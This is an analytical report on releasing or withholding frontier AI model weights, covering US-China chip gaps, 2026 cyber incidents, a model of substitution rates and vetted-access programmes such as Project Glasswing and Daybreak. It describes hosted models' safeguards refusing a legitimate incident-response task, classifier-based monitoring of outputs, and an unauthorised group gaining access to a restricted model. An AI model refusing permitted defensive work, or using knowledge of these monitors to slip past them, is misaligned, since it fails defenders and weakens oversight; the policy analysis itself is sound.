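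Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which the United States restricts China from buying. NTIA pointed out that published weights could weaken those restrictions, because a country that downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips used to train it. Harvey, for example, used Kimi K3 to get a specialised model without paying for the original training, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same with an American model.

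Published weights would spare the army or company the training, but they would not relieve a shortage of chips for running the model. Running thousands of copies at once takes many chips.

People who want to protect the American lead also assume that it matters militarily. McFaul and Bresnick report that many Chinese strategists expect the side that better develops and adopts AI to gain an advantage in future wars. But a model has to become part of an army's equipment and training before it can change a battle, and the lead over the best open models is only months. Such a short lead would be decisive only if armies adopted new models very quickly or if the lead grew, for example because the leading country's AI sped up its own research. We can't tell from procurement records which of these will happen.

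### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the July letter on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its models. In his view, the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

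Amodei's second concern is that open weights may make misuse by criminals and terrorists more likely. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

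Public evidence about the Chinese army doesn't match the secret model that Amodei describes. To McFaul and Bresnick's knowledge, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models, and the army buys or downloads them. A secret programme would be unlikely to appear in public procurement documents, but the finding supports Amodei's conclusion about chips even if no such programme exists. If the army depends on commercial laboratories, slowing those laboratories slows the army too.

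Amodei was writing about Chinese models, and the reasoning changes when an American company publishes its own model. Chip controls stop China from training a model that needs more chips than China has. If an American company trained that model and published the weights, China would have the model anyway. The tests Amodei proposes would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risks arise when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). A model could pass all of them and still be very useful for military logistics or intelligence analysis, which none of the three measures directly covers.

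### How large is the gap in computing power?

Amodei bases his case for chip controls on the claim that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but this counts what Chinese companies own and excludes smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

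Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory, because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that Chinese factories make in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China is expected to supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

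American policy could narrow the gap much faster. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

These figures support Amodei's view that chips are where the United States has the most leverage. But although the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, the best Chinese models are only months behind. Amodei says this is because distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Another likely reason is that the American total includes chips used to serve customers rather than to train new models. The shortage of chips may still have kept China from overtaking the United States so far.

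### Does Anthropic's position serve its business?

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese models to protect its sales. A ban would help the company. Harvey had been customising models from Anthropic and others before it built on Kimi K3, and a ban would have ruled out Kimi K3. Amodei nevertheless opposed a ban, while acknowledging in the statement that it would have protected Anthropic from competition.

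The charge applies much better to the measures that Amodei does support. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and action against distillation protects Anthropic's product. Mandatory tests could also burden open developers more, because they can't respond to a failed test by adding filters and monitoring around the model. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, which would reduce this burden but not remove it for frontier models.

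Nvidia's interest is the opposite of Anthropic's, since chip controls reduce its sales in China and open models bring it customers. Neither company is neutral. But the case for chip controls doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because the estimates of computing power come from Epoch AI and the military procurement records come from McFaul and Bresnick, who work at a research centre.

### Where the aims collide

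The main policies affect the three aims in different ways:

| Policy | Capability lead | Winning users | Preventing misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the best American models | Gives much of it away | Helps most | Makes it harder |
| Publish American models from behind the frontier | Costs little | Helps if they can compete with Chinese models | Depends on what is already public |
| Keep the best American models closed | Preserves it while rivals lag | Loses users who need the weights | Helps until open models catch up |
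| Restrict chip sales to China | Helps | May encourage the spread of Chinese chips | Helps indirectly, by slowing Chinese open models |
| Ban American firms from using Chinese models | Little effect | Gains some at home, none abroad | Little effect |
| Test all powerful models before release | Little direct effect | May delay releases | Helps, fully only if China takes part |

The Action Plan tries to both win users and keep the capability lead by exporting American technology to allies and denying it to rivals. This can work for chips, because a government can allow them into one country and keep them out of another, though smugglers will get some through. Open weights can't be exported selectively, because anything an American company publishes for users in India or Kenya is available to the Chinese army the same day.

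Winning users also conflicts with preventing misuse. To draw developers away from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American company has to offer something they can't already get. If that includes a greater ability to attack computer systems, the improvement that attracts users also increases the risk of misuse.

The conflict is less severe when users choose a model for qualities that don't help a hacker. A law firm or a ministry may want one that is cheap to run, handles the local language well or has a generous licence. A model's general ability can also differ from its hacking ability, as it did in GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. An American open model could therefore compete for ordinary work without leading in the most dangerous skills. Since China already has models nearly as good, publishing it would reduce the American lead only slightly.

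## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Developers that withhold a powerful model often say they are giving defenders time to prepare. Withholding it does this only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. An intelligence service may have several other ways to get the same ability, while a hospital's two-person IT staff may have none. Each side of this dispute can cite an incident from 2026.

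### A defender whom closed models refused

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used a malicious dataset in July 2026 to run code on a company machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days, without any of the attacker's data leaving the company.

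Supporters of open release took this as proof of their case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to spread them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* refers to the "superiority of open-weight AI systems" for cyber defence.

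The incident supports a narrower conclusion. Hugging Face had access to more capable models than GLM-5.2, but their refusals stopped it. A provider could remove that obstacle without publishing any weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) suggests an emergency mode for incident responders whose identity the provider has checked, with tamper-evident logs and a review afterwards. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

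The models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which OpenAI was testing with their refusals reduced. The attacker was not a criminal with a downloaded model. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in, and publishing them would not have either.

We also can't learn from a single incident how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how quickly a provider would have granted an exception, or how much longer the analysis would have taken without GLM-5.2. As Commey points out, measuring these would require trials in which matched teams respond to the same intrusion with different models.

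### An attacker with freely available tools

Between late September and early October 2026, someone stole customer data from several South Korean banks. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes servers that the firm linked to the campaign. ARTEX is an open-source Chinese program that uses AI models to probe computer systems for weaknesses. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model and also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) reports that the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records by mid-October.

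CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers considers the attacker relatively unskilled. Asked in an interview what AI had enabled this person to do, he answered "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). The AI tools found vulnerable websites and carried out SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a website's input. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) quotes South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, as similarly saying that people can now hack "with ease even without specialized skills". A report from the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called the breaches an "early warning" about Chinese open models.

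The breaches are good evidence that AI can make a weak attacker much more capable, but much poorer evidence about open weights, because it is unclear from the Korea Times' report whether the attacker ran the DeepSeek model independently or used DeepSeek's own API. If the attacker used the API, publishing the weights made no difference, and DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account.

The victims' defences were also poor. Meyers told Moon that the compromised systems had "no security and poor hygiene". The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a loan inquiry service for brokers, but did not breach the core banking platforms. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed. SQL injection is decades old, and free programs automated much of it long before language models could write code, so a slightly more skilled criminal might not have needed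 AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike can't confirm who the attacker was, which makes it harder to know what this person could have done without AI.

Three weeks later the firm found a China-linked espionage group using ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group ran it with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Losing access to DeepSeek might have stopped the bank thief, but it would probably only have inconvenienced the spies, who could switch to another model.

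Collecting more incidents would not settle the matter, because prevented break-ins, unlike successful ones, mostly don't make the news. There is no incident to count if a company used an open model to find and close a security hole before anyone exploited it.

### Commey's three groups

Commey's paper sets out a mathematical model of the release decision that treats able adversaries, opportunists and defenders separately. Able adversaries, such as states, organised criminal groups and well-funded competitors, can pursue other routes if a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunists attack when doing so takes little money or effort, so public access increases their number. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems.

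When a developer withholds a model, capable adversaries and defenders each look for an adequate substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them the same capability for their task. They might develop their own model, steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign company to publish something as good. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was adequate for reading an attacker's log but might not be adequate for running an attack on a well-defended network.

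Commey gives each group a substitution rate, and the group's average wait for a substitute is one divided by that rate. A rate of 0.5 per year, for example, means an average wait of two years. If an actor pursues several routes at once, Commey adds up their rates. A spy agency that could expect to steal a model in four years (a rate of 0.25) or to get an equivalent from a foreign release in two (0.5) has a combined rate of 0.75 and an average wait of 16 months. In Commey's baseline, capable adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

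Commey then proves that restriction gives able adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The proof measures how long each group can expect to have the capability, counting early years more heavily than later ones. For a group with substitution rate λ and a discount rate ρ, the result is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

which increases with λ, so the faster group always comes out ahead. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, able adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. The advantage is real but amounts to only about two months. It's also an average, and in roughly 42% of cases the defenders would still find a substitute first.

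### Who gains most from release

Adversaries' advantage in access doesn't by itself make release the better choice, because release also benefits people who had no access at all. Commey calculates that, at the baseline rates, an able adversary such as a spy has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year of the model being withheld, so immediate release makes a difference in the remaining 39% of cases. It makes a difference in 50% of cases for defenders, and in nearly every case for opportunists, such as petty criminals, who have no other means of access.

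Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2), so release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. This could happen where most defenders work for large firms that can buy hosted access. In another example, adversaries find substitutes faster but still gain more from release, because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

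If the other inputs are held fixed, the case for release gets stronger the faster adversaries can find substitutes for the model, because withholding it then achieves less. Sometimes release becomes the better option once substitution is fast enough, but sometimes opportunists would do so much damage with a released model that withholding it remains better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

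In the extreme case, a rival state already has an equivalent model, so withholding a model does not delay that state. The decision then depends on whether the benefits of release to defenders and other users would outweigh the harm from opportunists and irreversible losses.

### How much time a defender-first window buys

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Software security has long used a similar arrangement, in which whoever discovers a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before announcing it. Commey calls this head start successful only if the defenders finish putting protection in place, not just receive the model, before a capable adversary finds a substitute and before the public release.

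Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the adversary's substitution rate and t the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

P = m/(m+s) × (1 − exp(−(m+s)t))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose that, on average, defenders need two years to deploy (m = 0.5) and an adversary needs three months to find a substitute (s = 4), and that the window lasts a year. Then m/(m+s) is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second part is 1 − exp(−4.5), or 0.989, so P is about 0.110. Extending the window forever would raise P only to 0.111, because the adversary will almost certainly have found a substitute by the end of the first year.

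A second example uses Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year, or an average deployment time of just under five months. The average substitution time is 5.5 months, so s is about 2.18. The probability of success is then about 0.37 with a three-month window and about 0.53 with a one-year window, so most of the one-year window's benefit comes in the first three months. If defenders worked twice as fast, the probability for the three-month window would rise to about 0.58, a larger gain than from extending the window to a year.

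The example is illustrative and uses 5.5 months, the midpoint of AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. That lag is measured on benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how quickly a particular attacker acquires the capability. A state that steals a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one to match it. A criminal group may need months after the open release to build a working operation around the model. The open model also has to be adequate for the attack in question, which a similar benchmark score doesn't guarantee.

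### The four policies compared

Commey compares the defender-first window, which ends in a public release with safeguards, with controlled access, open release with safeguards, and open release with minimal restrictions. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. In the baseline, this cuts opportunistic misuse to 4% of what it would be if anyone could download the model without safeguards. Under open release with safeguards, able adversaries remove the safeguards, but many opportunists don't bother or don't know how. Commey assumes in the baseline that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%.

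For each policy the model adds up benefits such as privacy and competition, then subtracts the continuing harm and a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores matter:

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 test points where it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
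| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights without safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The window wins the baseline narrowly. Its best length is 1.72 years, but Commey capped windows at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. (A developer would also find it hard to keep a model among selected users for that long while rivals published theirs.)

Commey tested how far the ranking depends on the baseline numbers by varying thirteen of them together, in 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges. Open weights with safeguards came first most often, in 43.6% of the combinations. That share is not the probability that the policy is right, because nobody has shown that the combinations are equally likely or that the real world lies within the ranges. The shares also depend on the ranges: controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed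 them and in 32.3% when they were widened, almost level with open weights with safeguards.

Controlled access was the best option at 25.3% of the points where able adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% at the lowest level of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% at the highest. Over these ranges, the case for keeping a model closed depended more on opportunistic misuse than on how quickly able adversaries found substitutes, although governments mostly talk about rival states. The share for controlled access also fell from 31.5% where the benefits of openness were smallest to 6.5% where they were largest.

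Another test assumed that people need time to make use of a published model. At the baseline settings, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders turned the model into working protection sooner than able adversaries turned it into attacks. Organisations like the South Korean firms, which had left ordinary weaknesses unrepaired, would find that hard.

### Where the assumptions fail

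Commey's formulas assume constant rates, so an adversary who has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next month than one who started yesterday. But substitutes often become available all at once, when a company publishes a new model. If the adversary in the second example had to wait exactly 5.5 months for a substitute, rather than 5.5 months on average, the three-month window would succeed with a probability of about 0.46 instead of 0.37, and the one-year window with about 0.68 instead of 0.53. A predictable lag is therefore better for defenders than the formulas imply, and an early theft is worse for them.

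The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when Moonshot publishes an AI model, both can download it the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, restriction gives neither group much of an advantage in access, and any advantage depends on who can run the AI model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, which an intelligence agency can obtain more easily than a small hospital can.

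Commey models opportunists more simply, which probably makes controlled access look too good. In the calculations, their misuse stays at the same low level for as long as the developer keeps its model closed. But opportunists can also get foreign open models, whatever an American developer decides. If the bank thief did use downloaded weights, they came from a Chinese company that no American release policy covers. Withholding a model from such people therefore becomes less useful over time, and Commey's calculations don't include that decline.

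How badly restriction hurts defenders depends on its form. When a company sells access to a model through a public API, most defenders can use it on the first day unless its safeguards block their work. Commey's result about slower defenders therefore applies much better to a restricted model like Mythos Preview than to an ordinary closed model.

The most basic weakness is that Commey invented the numbers, as the paper states. It lists what researchers would have to measure, including how long capable adversaries and ordinary defenders each need to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, how many attackers exist only because a model is public, and how often providers block legitimate defence. Even large official programmes publish little of this. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes flaws found with AI to the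 people who can fix them, but its announcement gave no figures on how quickly they do.

A developer that says it is withholding a model to give defenders time should be able to name the attackers it expects to delay, explain which substitutes those attackers lack, and say what protections defenders will have in place and by when. Companies have reasons to avoid giving these details. Restricted access protects subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, and open release can win a company users while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

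### Software and biology

Commey's deployment rate varies greatly between kinds of danger. A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but testing the fix, distributing it and persuading people to install it often take much longer. Defenders also have to protect every component, because an attacker needs only one weak one.

In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) says that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but if the figure is roughly right, early access to a model that finds flaws could be very valuable to software companies, which can't repair flaws they don't know about. It would have done less for the South Korean firms, which needed to secure neglected systems. Rules about how they run their networks may also have slowed them, and no decision about releasing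 a model would remove that kind of delay. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the authorities were considering easing network-separation requirements so that firms could strengthen their AI-based defences.

Biology may favour attackers much more strongly. In the July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but producing enough doses and distributing them worldwide took far longer.

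Under Commey's formula, if protection takes three years on average (m = 0.33) and the adversary again needs 5.5 months to find a substitute, a one-year window has a probability of success of about 0.12, and a longer one cannot raise it above 0.13. The 5.5 months come from cyber tests and may be far too short for biology. If substitution took ten years on average, the probability would be about 0.27 for a one-year window and about 0.68 for a five-year window, though a five-year window is hard to distinguish from a decision not to publish.

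Early access to the model would also speed up only part of the work. It might help scientists design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Governments can prepare other protections without the model, such as better ventilation or stocks of masks, which work against many diseases.

Amodei's argument expresses a worry about future models and is not based on measurements, and Amodei accepts that testing should decide the matter. The strength of the argument depends on whether a model enables people to make a biological weapon they could not otherwise make. If it does, opportunistic misuse would be severe and the losses irreversible, which are the conditions in which Commey's model most favours control. If the model mainly repeats what a trained biologist already knows, the case for withholding it is much weaker.

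Developers usually can't decide separately whether to release each capability, because the same weights may contain both a useful ability to find software flaws and dangerous knowledge of biological viruses. A good argument for giving every defender the ability to find flaws does not justify publishing the knowledge of viruses. To release only the useful ability, a developer would have to keep the biological knowledge out of the model or remove it in a way that users could not easily undo.

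## How does selective sharing of a frontier model work?

Selective sharing means giving a model only to chosen users, organisations or countries. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026, mainly to help people who defend computer systems. They kept the weights on their own or a cloud company's machines and gave the chosen users accounts. Some accounts gave access to a model that the public could not use, and others gave access to a public model with fewer safeguards against its use for hacking.

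### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

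Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits are a discount on Anthropic's own product, for which participants would later pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while the security groups could use the donations to pay people to repair software.

About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing on June 2, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries, and a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The first came within weeks of the April announcement, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks (Kraprayoon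 and Mittelsteadt, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*). Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 followed in August.

The public got a model of this class in June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and blocked it from security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the blocks would also stop some legitimate work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). On October 6, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for the Mythos models themselves.

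### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI started with a model it was already selling. A request to find flaws in code can come from a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) proposed checking who was asking. Verified users would get fewer refusals, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

In April the company extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria and automated identity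 checks.

OpenAI later made the programme part of a larger one called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work with the company's main models. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks, such as penetration testing, in which a hired tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. By September 3 the programme had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and aimed for defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. It gave priority to American water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers.

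Anthropic's Glasswing began with organisations whose software millions of others rely on, so that one repair would protect many people. OpenAI's programme admitted far more defenders but kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. By October Anthropic was also admitting individuals, and the two programmes had become very similar.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26, OpenAI released its three new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the US government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners, around 20 companies, which implies that it could also have refused them, a power OpenAI's wording doesn't mention. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to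 roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that President Trump had signed an order earlier that month asking developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review before release.

OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards would stop misuse without disrupting ordinary work. Classifiers, programs that sort text as acceptable or suspicious, check the model's answer as it is generated. If one flags an answer in a higher-risk case, the system can pause it while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. Flags can also prompt a review of the whole account, because a persistent attacker may be easier to recognise over many conversations than in one.

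Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the public release came on July 9. Thirteen days is enough time to find faults in a filter but not to secure much software. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch, and at Commey's baseline rates, a 13-day head start gives defenders only about an 8% chance of getting protection in place first. OpenAI objected to making this kind of preview the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders and others.

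### How a developer checks applicants

Anthropic has published its admission rules in detail. Its programme has had three tiers since October, and Glasswing members moved into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
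| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. Both describe the work they want to do. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

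These checks verify an applicant's identity better than their purpose. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance, but Anthropic mostly has to take the team's word for it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards.

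Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards. Members of Anthropic's programme still face the usual blocks on dangerous biology, and every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on the same models by tier, whereas OpenAI has also trained separate, more permissive models.

Approved users give up some privacy in return for access. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse, and OpenAI may restrict its permissive models where it can't see how customers use them. A bank searching for security flaws in its own systems therefore leaves a record of those flaws with the developer. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, and already exempts some customers from retention.

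### An account, a result or a file

A developer can also share a model's output without letting people talk to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model themselves. A customer who submits code to a scanning tool receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an attack. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 in this way.

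Security firms can pass on the benefit in the same way. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), an approved firm such as IBM or Accenture uses the model on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access. A small hospital could get help from a model it would not qualify to use itself. But a tool built for one task is a poor substitute for direct access when defenders don't know in advance what they need to ask, as when Hugging Face's team had to work out what an intruder had done.

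Handing over the weights would give a partner much more control. The partner could run the model on a classified or isolated network, which an intelligence agency or an army might insist on. But the developer could no longer enforce its safeguards or end the partner's access, and every recipient would have to guard the weights as well as the developer does. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model in this way, and they soon leaked.

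### Differential access, at home and among allies

The theory behind these programmes slightly predates them. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon say they coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It means shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The proposal has three levels. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, even by publishing weights. They would manage access to riskier ones, with fewer restrictions for the most capable and important defenders. Very few users would get the most dangerous abilities, and a government might run the model itself and test other organisations' systems as a service.

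The 2025 report suggested, among other ideas, that a small coalition of "keystone defenders" repair widely used software first. Its examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners. Ee and Kraprayoon nevertheless think the programmes neglect half of the report's proposal, because developers manage access but do too little to promote it. They call for an effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, in which governments would choose the defenders who most need help, pay for tools suited to a water company or a hospital, and send engineers to install them.

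Governments can receive early access to test a model or to defend their own networks. OpenAI announced that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI for testing. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want Washington to negotiate agreements covering current and future models, partly because government agencies use custom software that no Glasswing partner is responsible for repairing. They also want the agreements to include cheaper models, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones.

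Allies could have their own tiers of access. For example, a close ally's security agency might use the model directly, while organisations elsewhere received results through an approved firm. So far, developers have mostly admitted foreign organisations one at a time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI offered the EU its GPT-5.5-Cyber model before Anthropic made a comparable offer, according to Quartz (2026), so rivalry between developers can also widen access.

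An ally that relies on a hosted model depends on the host country for access. After the US government halted access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic first restored it for "a set of US organizations", according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign ministry that had built its defences around the model would have had to wait. The ministry could avoid that risk by using a weaker open model, which is one reason selective sharing may not keep allies from adopting Chinese open models.

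### Who gets left out, and who decides

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they stay exposed. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that large American firms dominated the first Glasswing group, while many hospitals, utilities and ports lack the staff to use a model even if they get one.

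When Glasswing leads to a repair in shared software such as Linux or Firefox, the repair protects a clinic in Kenya as well as a bank in New York, once the clinic installs the update. It doesn't help with a badly configured server or a program that one ministry commissioned for itself. The later programmes deal with these problems better, through individual applications, security firms and OpenAI's $1 billion, but the money goes first to the United States. OpenAI said in September that it intended to extend the offer to partner countries in the following weeks, but a poor country that is not a partner may get nothing.

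A second objection is that private companies, or the officials who advise them, end up deciding which firms gain a competitive advantage. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos Preview at the start, and rivals without it had to compete with them. Axios reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Published criteria make favouritism harder, and Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. But it can withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind, which would answer the objection better than any criteria the company writes itself.

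Choosing who gets access is still difficult when a government is involved. Officials know more than a developer about threats and about which systems a country can't do without, but they may also favor domestic firms or political allies. They chose around 20 companies for the GPT-5.6 preview, and the public can't check that choice without knowing the reasons.

### Leaks and theft

In the first known leak from Glasswing, an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, Fortune (2026) reported in April, citing Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from another company, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

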